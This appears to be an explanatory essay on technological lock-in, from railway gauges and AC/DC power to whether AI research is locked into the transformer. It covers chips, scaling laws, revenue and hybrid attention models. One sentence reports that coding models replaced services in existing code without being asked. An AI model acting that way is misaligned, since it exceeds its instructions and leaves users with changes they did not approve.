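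Gross argues that the cartel helped by giving the railways somewhere to coordinate and by keeping rates high enough to repay them for changing gauge. He leaves open whether they would have changed at that time without it. Railways in other regions had already given up gauges of 4 feet 10 inches, 5 feet 6 inches and 6 feet without belonging to this cartel. Puffert attributes those changes to the growth of large railway systems and cooperation between independent companies. The railways needed some way to act together, but it probably didn't have to be a price-fixing agreement.

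In the 1850s, residents of Erie, Pennsylvania, tore up railway track to stop a gauge conversion that would have ended the town's business of transferring goods and passengers. Dan Bogart's review of Puffert's book, quoted in Klein (2010), *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency*, notes that railway builders understood that adoption of a gauge encourages further adoption, and tried to lock in the gauge they favoured.

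The South also converted to the incumbent gauge, and since most engineers favour a wider one, the Southern railways may have given up a slightly better gauge for a more common one. Puffert finds no significant part of the world where railways have escaped the early history of their gauge. Wherever they have resolved a difference, they have adopted one of the earliest gauges. Some differences have lasted because they became too expensive to remove before anyone saw the value of doing so. Spain, for example, has kept its wide gauge because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

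Unlike the Southern railways, which switched by agreement, Sweden changed its side of the road by law. Swedes drove on the left, although neighbouring Norway and Finland drove on the right. In a 1955 referendum about 83 percent of voters chose to stay on the left, but parliament voted for the change in 1963, the kind of decree that Arthur's island would have needed. The whole country moved to the right early on 3 September 1967.

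### Devices that connect rivals

Before 1886, Southern railways coped with the difference in gauge by swapping bogies, the wheeled frames under the cars. From the 1870s, steam hoists at the border lifted each car so that workers could fit bogies of the other gauge. Each car took only a few minutes, but a whole train took much longer, and each exchange point needed a yard full of spare bogies. A car on borrowed bogies had to run slowly, damaged the track and could tip over on curves. The cost of all this rose with traffic, so full conversion became more attractive as trade grew.

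A converter worked out differently in electricity supply. Thomas Edison's first power stations, from 1882, supplied direct current (DC), which flows in one direction. Its rival was alternating current (AC), which reverses many times a second. The difference mattered because of losses in the wires. If a wire with resistance R delivers power P at voltage V, it loses

P² × R ÷ V².

Sending the same power through the same wire at ten times the voltage cuts the loss to a hundredth. In the 1880s, transformers could raise the voltage of AC for transmission and lower it again for use, but nobody had an equally cheap way to do this with DC, so a DC station could supply customers only within about a mile.

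Customers had already bought DC motors, though, and utilities had laid DC cables under the streets. The rotary converter, which came into use in the 1890s, turned AC into DC. A utility could generate AC at a large, distant station and convert it near its old customers, who didn't have to replace anything. Paul David and Julie Ann Bunn, in *The economics of gateway technologies and network evolution* (1988), used this case to show how a device that joins two incompatible systems can change the contest between them. AC took over generation and long-distance transmission, and DC survived in the old districts. Consolidated Edison didn't end its last DC service in New York until 2007.

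A converter makes it easier for a new technology to enter, but also for the old one to stay. The rotary converter helped AC more than DC because a utility needed it only where it supplied DC districts, while the savings from AC applied to the whole system. Bogie exchange brought Southern railways no such savings and only made it cheaper to keep a different gauge. Google's tools for connecting Rust to C++ in Android serve much the same purpose as the rotary converter.

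### Markets where a rival can improve

A rival can also survive in a market that the incumbent serves badly and improve there until it can compete more widely. Small sales can be enough because the gain from making more units depends on how many a producer has already made. If each doubling of total output cuts unit cost by 20 percent, making 1,000 more units cuts unit cost by 20 percent for a producer that has made 1,000, but by about 0.03 percent for one that has made a million.

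Lithium-ion batteries followed this path. Sony began selling them in 1991, at first for video cameras, whose buyers would pay a high price for lightness. Mobile phones and laptops then created a much larger market. In 2008 Tesla delivered its first car, the Roadster, which ran on 6,831 cells of the kind used in laptops. Micah Ziegler and Jessika Trancik estimate that the price of lithium-ion cells fell by about 97 percent between 1991 and 2018. Buyers of cameras and phones paid for much of that progress.

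Early electric cars also had a niche in cities, where electricity was available and most trips were short. That niche shrank because petrol cars could compete in it. Petrol cars improved faster than batteries did, and a household that could afford only one car had good reason to buy one that could also leave town. Lithium-ion batteries, by contrast, had a niche in laptops, where petrol engines could not compete.

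Canada's heavy-water reactors lasted longer but did not spread far either. They had loyal customers at home, and Canadian companies sold some abroad. But a foreign utility could use Canada's experience only by ordering a complete station, with its own fuel arrangements and trained staff, whereas a carmaker could try laptop cells by buying a few thousand.

### Conditions for escape

| Change | Time taken | Who paid | Was it planned? |
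|---|---|---|---|
| Southern railway gauge | 11 months from the decision | The railways, which kept their rates unchanged | Yes, to the day |
| Swedish driving side | 4 years from parliament's vote | The public | Yes, to the hour |
| DC to AC | Over a century until New York's last DC service ended | Utilities and their customers | No |
| Petrol to electric cars | 34 years from Sony's battery to a quarter of new sales | Buyers of electronics, then governments and car buyers | Only the later part |

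Each of the two fast changes had a body whose decisions could bind almost everyone involved, and neither needed new technology. By 1885 most of the country's trains already ran on standard gauge, so it was known to work. The electric car first needed a better battery, which carmakers in 1950 could not have obtained by agreeing to switch.

Cowan, who wrote the history of reactors, and Staffan Hultén also studied the electric car in *Escaping lock-in* (1996). They named six things that can help displace an entrenched technology: a crisis in the old technology, regulation, a technical breakthrough, a change in taste, niche markets and new scientific results. The electric car has since had most of them, including a technical breakthrough in the lithium-ion battery, regulation through emission standards and new scientific evidence on climate change. The list omits coordination, probably because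 it matters less for cars than for railways, since a driver can switch without waiting for other drivers, provided there are chargers.

Gregory Unruh put more weight on institutions in *Understanding carbon lock-in* (2000) and *Escaping carbon lock-in* (2002). In his account, companies, regulators, engineering schools and habits grow up around a technology such as the petrol car and support each other. Governments then prefer to treat the harm, for instance by requiring catalytic converters, or to improve parts of the system, because replacing all of it would threaten too many people. He expected that pressure for deeper change would usually have to come from outside the system.

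Japan fits this description well. Its carmakers have long met fuel economy rules with hybrids, which add an electric motor to a petrol engine. Hybrids made up about a third of new cars there in 2025, while electric cars made up less than 3 percent despite subsidies, according to the IEA. The agency also blames the low share of electric cars on a shortage of chargers and the many apartment buildings without private parking. The United States shows the risk of relying on governments for the outside pressure, since its government withdrew the tax credits before electric cars could compete without them.

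## What gives the leading approach to AI its growing advantage?

Petrol cars kept their lead partly because filling stations, mechanics and mass production had developed around them. The transformer architecture behind most leading AI models has similar support from chips, software, engineers' experience, benchmarks and revenue, and recently from AI models that help with research. Some of this support favours transformers in particular, but much of it would help any large neural network, and some helps only the company that has it.

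### Chips

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does this slowly because it handles few numbers at a time and is often idle until data arrives from memory. A graphics processing unit (GPU), which chipmakers first developed for video games and animation, does many simple multiplications at once.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced that term for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks, which lost at first. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors could not train networks with many layers. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later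 another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

The advantage can grow because chipmakers improve the operations that their customers use most. Suppose that matrix multiplication takes up a share m of a design's running time on an ordinary processor, and that a new chip does this part k times faster but the rest no faster. The whole design then runs

1 ÷ (1 − m + m/k)

times faster. The table applies this to two invented designs.

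| Share of running time spent on matrices | Speed-up if the chip is 100 times faster at matrices | Speed-up if it is 200 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 67 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 4.9 |

Doubling the chip's speed at matrix calculations makes the design that already suited it a third faster, but the other only 2 percent faster. Hooker cites the real case of capsule networks, which some researchers hoped would recognise objects from any angle better than existing networks did. In 2019 Barham and Isard reported that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips, called TPUs.

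*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes the same feedback for transformers. A type of model that trains efficiently on the available chips attracts larger implementations, better tools and more investment, and its success can then look inevitable. The paper adds that this feedback does not prove that any alternative was better.

It is less clear whether chips now favour transformers over other neural networks. In 2022 Nvidia added what it called a "transformer engine" to its GPUs, and in 2024 the start-up Etched announced a chip that would run only transformers. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) warned in *Beyond Moore's Law* that such specialisation could sideline text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. But many text diffusion models are transformers, which weakens the example.

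Most chips are still not that specialised. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) lists several transformer-specific designs, but as research projects. According to *Focus Session* (2026), existing AI chips mainly target dense matrix arithmetic and convolutional networks, an older type used for images, and offer little direct support for operations specific to transformers. *LENS* (2026) names two such operations, softmax and layer normalisation, which keep the numbers inside a transformer in a suitable range. They make up a small part of the computation, the transformer's remaining 1 percent in the table, but can still slow down the whole model because they don't fit the matrix units.

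There is strong evidence that GPUs favoured designs built on matrix multiplication, but little evidence that they favour transformers over other designs of that kind. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026), which proposes a rival convolutional network, credits the transformer's success to its fit with GPUs but says that the rival also trains efficiently on them.

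A design that needs a different chip faces a much higher barrier. Hooker put the cost of a next-generation chip at 30 to 80 million dollars and the development time at two to three years, and noted that a chip pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore want to see lasting demand before they build a chip, but researchers need the chip to show that the design is worth using.

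### Software

Software can give one approach an advantage in the same way. Until the mid-1990s, universities expected AI students to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that suited the leading approach of the time, writing down knowledge as logical rules. Hooker points out that both languages were awkward for neural networks, so researchers working on them usually had to write their own low-level code.

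Neural networks now have the better tools. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language-technology researchers. One recalled having spent about 90 percent of their time rebuilding methods from other people's papers. Researchers now download the code, usually written for PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks, and new students can start useful work within weeks instead of six months. In 2021, 46.7 percent of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a transformer that Google had released in 2018. Not all of them used it, but no earlier method had been cited by so large a share.

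Interviewees described these tools as hidden funding. A research group can attempt far more if its project fits the tools, so other projects take more effort by comparison. Some interviewees strongly disliked Python but chose it anyway because it had the libraries and other researchers used it, just as typists once learned QWERTY because offices had it.

The interviews are good evidence about researchers' experience, though the interviewees were mostly successful people at Western institutions. They don't show that any particular library is hard to replace. Libraries in the archive rise and fall in popularity, with each new leader reaching a higher peak than the last, and the field moved from Google's TensorFlow to PyTorch within a few years. The transformer survived that change because programmers could rewrite it for the new library.

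Engineers tune the code beneath the libraries to particular chips. FlashAttention, for example, gives the same results as ordinary attention but moves less data in and out of the GPU's memory. A rival architecture that needs half as many calculations as a transformer can still be slower until someone tunes its code in a similar way. Chips can also be held back by a lack of good software, and *The xPU-athalon* (2026), which compared eight AI accelerators running language models, stresses the need for robust software.

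Missing software can't explain every neglected idea. Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) note in *Should attention be all we need?* that real neurons transform their inputs before adding them up, whereas artificial ones add first. Copying the real neurons would often mean changing a single line of code, yet few researchers do it. Fishman and Hancox-Li say this is because the field cares about what works, not about resembling the brain.

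### Predictable results

Developers also know much more about transformers than about rival architectures. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI trained transformers of many sizes and found that the prediction error, which training is meant to reduce, fell smoothly as computation increased. The error was roughly proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computation, so ten times as much computation cut it by about 11 percent. Such regularities are called scaling laws.

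Returns diminish steeply, with each improvement costing ten times as much as the one before, but they are valuable to developers because they are predictable. A company about to spend a very large sum on one model can first train a few small ones to estimate the result. One of the researchers interviewed called scaling "a reliable recipe" in which more resources give more useful behaviour.

Like Cowan's planner, an AI developer gains from trying an uncertain design only if it will have enough later chances to use what it learns. A company that can afford to train only one large model a year, and whose competitors are about to release theirs, has few such chances. It has good reason to choose the predictable improvement from its current architecture, even if another architecture would be better after ten years of work.

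The knowledge also improves with use. In 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. Its model with 70 billion adjustable connections outperformed its earlier one with 280 billion. Much other knowledge is never published. Some interviewees thought that outsiders underestimate how much engineering a large model takes, and Fishman and Hancox-Li count researchers' skills and intuitions among the reasons the cost of switching to another approach is so high.

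But scaling laws can also help a rival, because researchers can fit the same kind of curve to any architecture. Suppose, with invented figures, that a transformer's error is C^(−0.05) and a rival's is 1.2 × C^(−0.07), where C is the amount of computation relative to the smallest test. The rival's error starts out 20 percent higher, is still 9 percent higher after a hundredfold increase in computation, and falls below the transformer's only after an increase of about 9,100 times. A team that tested up to the hundredfold increase and compared only the scores would drop the rival. If it fitted both curves, it would see that the rival's error falls faster, but to predict the crossover it would have to extrapolate to nearly a hundred times more computation than it had tested.

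Scaling laws are well supported for prediction error but much less so for usefulness, which people measure in many ways. They plausibly steer investment towards transformers, but the evidence for this is mostly researchers' own accounts.

### Benchmarks and reviewers

A benchmark is a standard test, with shared data and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare their systems. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue that benchmarks and types of model can reinforce each other. A successful type of model makes some tasks look important, researchers build benchmarks for those tasks, and the benchmarks then reward further work on the same type of model.

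The best evidence that scores can mislead comes from researchers who retested methods that had fallen behind. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe metric learning, in which a system learns to judge how similar two things are. Reported results improved for more than a decade, but most of the progress vanished once other researchers accounted for the newer methods' greater use of computation. In another case, researchers added the engineering improvements used in image-recognising transformers to convolutional networks, an older design. The convolutional networks became competitive again on large sets of images, so part of the transformer's lead had come from the engineering work put into it.

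Reviewers may strengthen the effect. One person Gururaja and colleagues interviewed said that papers that try to break with the current approach get bad reviews. Few others made so strong a claim. More of them complained that the field had grown so quickly that most reviewers were junior, and that the pressure to publish often left little time for unfamiliar methods, which take longer to get working.

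Benchmarks can also help a rival displace the leading approach. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field abandoned its earlier methods within a few years. Some interviewees said measurement had freed language research from elegant techniques that performed badly. Others blamed it for the neglect of neural networks before 2011, when they did not yet score well. Benchmarks therefore seem to help a rival that already performs well but hurt one that still needs ten years of development.

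The interviewees also said the advantage has a limit. After a breakthrough, researchers rush to apply the new method to every task, but once the easy results run out, publishing gets harder and people start looking for the method's flaws and for alternatives. Several interviewees nevertheless thought the latest concentration on a few methods had gone further than earlier ones.

### Revenue

Sales of one generation of models can pay for the next. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, filed a prospectus in October 2026 that shows this unusually clearly. The figures below, in billions of dollars, come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

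| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Part spent on serving customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Part spent on training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Operating loss | 2.1 | 0.69 |

In the first half of 2025, the revenue left after serving customers covered about an eighth of the cost of computing for training and research. In 2026 it was more than enough to cover all of it. Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, close to a billion dollars, between April and June 2026.

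The cycle in which sales pay for research is therefore very new, at least at Anthropic. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), the company's computing costs had far exceeded its revenue over the past three years, so investors paid for the earlier models. The latest figures may make the company's finances look slightly better than they are. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss* (2026) reports that its operations brought in 3.93 billion dollars more than they paid out in the first half of the year, but that Anthropic attributed part of the improvement to the timing of payments.

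Revenue strengthens the company more directly than it strengthens the transformer. Anthropic could spend the money on another architecture, and customers who pay for working software have little reason to care what kind of network wrote it. Its chip contracts tie the money more closely to the present approach. Anthropic has committed more than 500 billion dollars to six partners over a decade, and must pay for much of this capacity whether it uses it or not. An architecture that cannot use matrix-multiplying chips looks very expensive to a company that has committed itself to so many of them.

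### AI models that write the code

AI models have begun to do part of the work of AI research. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its products and systems in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share of code Claude writes is also a poor measure of its share of progress, since a person may have had the idea behind the code.

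OpenAI announced in September that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and over half of the system's successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

If these models work best with whatever is most common in their training data, they will speed up work on the leading approach most. The evidence from programming languages partly supports this. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models strongly prefer Python and widely used libraries. It warns of a feedback loop, because people use the code that models write and later models learn from it. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) summarises related work in which models favoured particular cloud companies and even replaced services in existing code without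 being asked. In such cases the advantage goes to a supplier rather than a design. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, expects this kind of dependence to make control over the tools that produce software strategically important.

Results on how well models write code in different languages are more mixed. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) tested four models on nine languages. They did well on Python and Java, and in several cases about as well on less common languages such as Lua, perhaps because Lua resembles Python. They did clearly worse on Gleam and MoonBit, for which hardly any training code exists. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) found no link between a language's popularity and models' performance, but its example is a model that solved 2.35 percent of the tasks in PHP and 2.05 percent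 in Java at the first attempt, and scores this low are weak evidence.

Success rates don't show how much effort a model needed. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) studied five models working as agents in four languages and counted the tokens, or pieces of text, that they read and produced. The models sometimes used far more tokens in the rarer languages, partly because they kept struggling with the syntax instead of improving the solution. Some first wrote a prototype in Python, then translated it.

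The strongest models use this habit to work in languages they know poorly. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) gave six agents tasks in four deliberately obscure languages. In two of the languages, the best agents often wrote Python programs that generated the required code, and they did much worse when forbidden to do so. Weaker models improved sharply when given helper code that a stronger model had written for this purpose, though the weakest did not.

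Python works here much as the rotary converter did in electricity supply. It makes the unfamiliar language easier to use and becomes more useful itself. A new neural architecture would probably be at less of a disadvantage than a new language, because researchers would write most of it in Python. It would still lack worked examples and tuned low-level code for the models to learn from.

### Does AI deepen old research directions or reopen neglected ones?

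*The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (Mabrok, 2026) describes how AI could either strengthen or weaken lock-in in science. If scientists use AI mainly to work faster within existing approaches, those approaches become more productive and harder to abandon. But AI's training data also contain ideas that scientists dropped, and a model has no career or specialised doctorate tied to one approach. It could match forgotten methods to current problems more thoroughly than any person.

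The direct evidence so far favours the first possibility. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, gave AI systems sets of five related papers and asked them to propose new research. They collected 219,655 ideas across 12 scientific fields and used a model to place each text as a point in space, with similar texts close together.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
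|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same research area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were closer together in every field except mathematics, although the instructions asked for novelty. In the second row, the human papers are later papers that cite at least one of the starting papers. Some may cite it only in passing, which would exaggerate how far human researchers had moved. The average distance from the starting papers was 0.382 when several agents with different roles discussed the proposals, compared with 0.265 for a single request to a model. GPT-5.4, the only leading commercial model among the five tested, produced the ideas that were closest together.

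Evidence from working scientists is weaker but points the same way. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics shrank by 4.63 percent. Most of that period predates AI agents, and scientists who adopt new tools early may differ from others in many ways. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on creativity.

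A model by the economist Joshua Gans, also described in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, could reconcile the two views. In it, AI fills the gaps between things people already know. Moderately capable AI makes work in familiar areas cheaper, so scientists do more of it. Only very capable AI leads them to choose more novel research. If the model is right, Tang and Yang's results describe the present stage and might not hold later.

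The case for neglected ideas rests mainly on cost. Testing a variation on the transformer takes little labour because the tools exist, while testing a new architecture may take years of programming. The table below gives an invented example, with the total cost of each test in millions of dollars, including one million for computing.

| | Variation on the transformer | New architecture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
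| Without AI (labour costs 0.5 and 5) | 1.5 | 6 | 4 |
| AI cuts labour by 90% in both | 1.05 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| AI cuts labour by 90% for the transformer and 20% for the new architecture | 1.05 | 5 | 4.8 |

If AI saves 90 percent of the labour on the transformer, it still makes the new architecture relatively cheaper to test as long as it saves at least 36 percent of the labour there. Coding agents have coped with obscure languages, which suggests that the strongest models could save more than that. In practice, AI made it cheaper to switch to a challenger when the Ladybird browser project translated C++ code into Rust.

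Cheaper testing helps a new architecture only if someone chooses to test it. OpenAI's staff still choose what its systems work on, and companies under competitive pressure have good reason to choose improvements to models they already sell. A university group with little money for programmers may gain more from cheap AI labour, because it has fewer commitments to existing models. But AI does not reduce computing costs in the same way, and a full-scale test of a new architecture needs about as many chips as a full-scale transformer.

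### Forces that work the other way

Chips are scarce. Anthropic's prospectus describes customer demand that has consistently exceeded the available computing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware, and the company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Electricity and grid connections also take time to arrange. When everyone wants the same chips and power, each new user raises the price for the others, as with Norway's good dam sites. Scarcity makes an architecture that needs less computation more attractive, but it also makes companies reluctant to use chips to look for one.

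The supply of training text is also limited. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that, on current trends, developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. They have since relied more on model-generated text and reinforcement learning. Hooker had already noted that a brain learns from far fewer labelled examples than a neural network and uses about as much energy as an electric shaver. This shows that learning with much less data and energy is possible, though not that researchers are close to building a system that does it.

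Returns to size can also shrink quickly within one architecture. Hooker compares two image-recognition networks, the newer of which had 41.1 million adjustable connections instead of 21.8 million but improved accuracy only from 78.8 to 80 percent. Returns to size have held up for longer in language models, but their prediction error follows a similar scaling law, in which each gain requires many times more resources than the last.

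Rivals can copy published methods. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and within a few years their competitors were building on it. Copying reduces any one company's lead but strengthens the architecture, because more engineers work on improving it. Some of the improvements also help other designs, such as the convolutional networks that borrowed from transformers. Companies now publish less about their largest models, which protects their lead and makes such borrowing harder.

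The chips now in use keep the market more open than Etched's design would. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as on GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, so it does not depend on a single chip design. All of these chips multiply matrices well, so a rival architecture that relies on the same operation can use them immediately. A network of "spiking" neurons, which respond only when their inputs change, could use much less energy, but Fishman and Hancox-Li note that it is hard to run efficiently on standard hardware. Anyone who wanted to develop it on the scale of today's transformers would have to pay for new chips as well as research.

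## Is AI development locked in today, and to what?

Whether AI development is locked in depends on the part in question. Almost nobody with serious funding is trying to replace neural networks, but developers are already replacing parts of the transformer, and they changed how they train language models as recently as 2024. The current AI paradigm has five levels, and most can change while the others stay the same.

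| Level | Leading since about | What a switch would replace | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks trained by gradient descent | 2012 | Most AI chips, libraries and researchers' skills | Locked in, perhaps to the best option |
| The transformer | 2018 | Tuned code and knowledge of how models improve with size | Not locked in |
| Pretrained language models | 2018 | Text datasets and the products that depend on them | A very large lead that could still change |
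| Reinforcement learning after pretraining | 2022 | The last stage of training | Convergence on a method that works |
| Agents that use tools | 2025 | The software around the model | A recent lead |

Gradient descent is the usual training algorithm, which adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that reduces the network's error.

A long lead does not prove lock-in. The best evidence is what developers do after a rival does well in a fair test.

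### Neural networks

Neural networks had largely displaced other methods in image and language research by about 2015. Fishman and Hancox-Li called this the first of two waves of unification. In the second, transformers displaced older kinds of neural network.

Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to find out whether a neglected approach could be better is to spend a similar amount of time and energy on it. Their example is a Bayesian method for recognising images, which would calculate explicit probabilities from stated assumptions.

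Even the best-known critics of today's AI mostly want to keep neural networks. The computer scientist Yann LeCun wants to replace language models with a different neural network. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) and something else. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks human-level AI will very likely use neural networks because the human brain is one.

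The brain is weaker evidence for gradient descent. As Fishman and Hancox-Li point out, the standard algorithm adjusts the whole network at once to reduce a single overall error, whereas brain cells seem to learn from local signals. Another training method might therefore work, but nobody has developed one far enough to compete. In David's neutral sense, this level looks locked in. Neural networks beat the older methods in open contests, so their lead was justified at the time, but those results are little evidence of how well methods that nobody has developed since could perform.

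### Replacing most of the attention layers

Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, takes a great deal of computation and memory on long texts. In full attention, each token has a key, which is used for matching, and a value, which holds its information. The model compares each new token's query with every earlier key and takes a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to the best matches. It has to keep all the keys and values in memory, and doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons.

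Linear attention leaves out the step that turns the scores into shares of a total. For a query q, the output is then

Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = qᵀ (Σ kᵢ vᵢᵀ),

where kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of the i-th earlier token. The sum in brackets on the right does not involve the query. The model can therefore add each token to one running table and discard its key and value. The table stays the same size however long the text is. The drawback is that a table with 128 rows can keep at most 128 keys completely separate, so in a longer text the model retrieves a blend of what it stored.

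Researchers proposed linear attention for transformers in 2020, but for years it did worse than full attention at modelling language, even on short texts. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) says this limited its use in products, because tasks such as completing code require a model to pick out exact tokens.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, then reported in *Kimi Linear* that a mixture of the two could beat full attention. Their hybrid has three layers of an improved linear attention for every layer of full attention. Before storing a new value, the improved version lets old entries fade at different speeds and removes what the new value's key previously retrieved.

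The team trained the hybrid and a matching full-attention model with the same recipe on 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid had 48 billion adjustable connections and used 3 billion at a time. It scored higher than the full-attention model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (51.0 against 47.2), and on RULER, which tests the use of long texts (84.3 against 81.3). It also needed up to 75 percent less memory for earlier tokens and wrote up to six times as fast with a million-token text.

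*Kimi Linear* also compared mixtures in smaller models with the same training budget. The table gives their perplexity on text unlike most of the training data. A perplexity of 5.65 means that the model's predictions of the next token were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 5.65 equally likely tokens.

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None (all full attention) | 5.77 |
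| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The best mixture is only about 2 percent better than full attention, and the advantage disappears when there are too few full-attention layers. The main gain is that a model that uses less compute performs at least as well.

These results come from a developer testing its own design, but other developers have reached similar conclusions. *Every Attention Matters* (2025) fitted scaling laws to both kinds of model and found that hybrids consistently had lower error. Its larger model has seven linear layers for each full one. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) adopted Moonshot's three-to-one mixture. It compared Moonshot's linear attention with the version in another hybrid, Qwen3-Next, and found that Moonshot's scored about 5 points higher on MMLU-Pro and 2 to 6 points higher in mathematics. These results support Moonshot's choice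 of linear attention, but do not show whether hybrids beat full attention.

Other hybrids, including IBM's Granite 4.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, use state-space models such as Mamba, which also compress earlier text into a fixed-size memory. In Moonshot's tests, a tiny two-layer network based on Mamba 2 failed all three memory tasks, including repeating a sequence backwards. That is a harsh test, because a real hybrid also has full-attention layers to help.

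Theory suggests that the full-attention layers in hybrid models will be hard to remove. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) found that when a model has to apply several functions in sequence, even an exponentially growing number of linear layers improves performance only marginally. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in working hybrids, linear layers help to form the query and full attention looks up the answer.

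### Hybrids among the strongest models

Within nine months, Moonshot used the design in a very large model, Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion connections. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that 69 of its 93 layers use linear attention and 24 use full attention. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, it ranked fourth of 580 models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, scoring 57.1 to the 59.9 of the leader, Claude Fable 5. Newer models have since moved ahead. On a revised version of the index in September, K3 scored 44, according to its competitor Xiaomi, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

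Kimi (2026) reports that K3 turns computation into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. Better data and training methods also contributed, so the figure does not show how much linear attention helped. Linear attention's effect on memory is clearer. SGLang, which makes software for running models, puts K3's memory use at 27 kilobytes per token, compared with 105 if all its layers used full attention. For a million-token text, that is about 28 gigabytes instead of 107.

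Moonshot had to do a lot of engineering to get these savings. The simplest program for its linear attention updates the table one token at a time, which makes poor use of a GPU's matrix units. Moonshot rewrote it to handle 16 tokens at once, so a million-token text takes 62,500 sequential steps instead of a million. In 2025 Moonshot described its new layers as compatible with existing software for reusing earlier calculations, but according to the K3 announcement they posed new challenges for that software. Moonshot wrote an addition to a widely used free program to solve them. An early version of K3 did most of the later tuning of the GPU code, so AI is already reducing the work needed for this kind of switch.

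Other developers are changing attention too. Raschka reports that GLM-5.3-Flash also uses Moonshot's linear attention, and that K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, no longer has any layer that consults the whole text. In its remaining 24 layers, each query consults at most 2,048 selected positions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps the transformer but compresses the keys and values and consults only some of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the full architecture of their strongest models, so some of these may already be hybrids.

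The transformer is not locked in as a whole. When a different kind of layer did well in a fair test, several developers adopted it within about a year. But the new layers use the same chips, training data and training algorithm as the old ones, which made the switch much easier.

Text diffusion would change the order in which a model writes. In May 2025 Google presented Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model. In Google's own tests it wrote much faster than the company's small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite model and roughly matched it on several coding benchmarks, but scored 40 percent on difficult science questions, compared with 56 percent for Flash-Lite. The same year a Chinese team reported that LLaDA, a diffusion transformer with 8 billion connections, performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. These results were promising for a young method, but the strongest open models of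 2026, such as K3 and DeepSeek-V4, still write from left to right.

### Language models against world models

World models are probably the best-funded alternative to pretrained language models. The term has several meanings, and LeCun uses it for something that lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", according to *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026). Developers train world models mostly on video and hope to use them in robots, cars and games.

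LeCun left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs in Paris. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the company's funding at 1.03 billion dollars. That is a lot for a new company, but Anthropic spent as much on computing every three weeks in the first half of 2026. O'Brien writes that investors are committing trillions of dollars to the leading chatbot developers.

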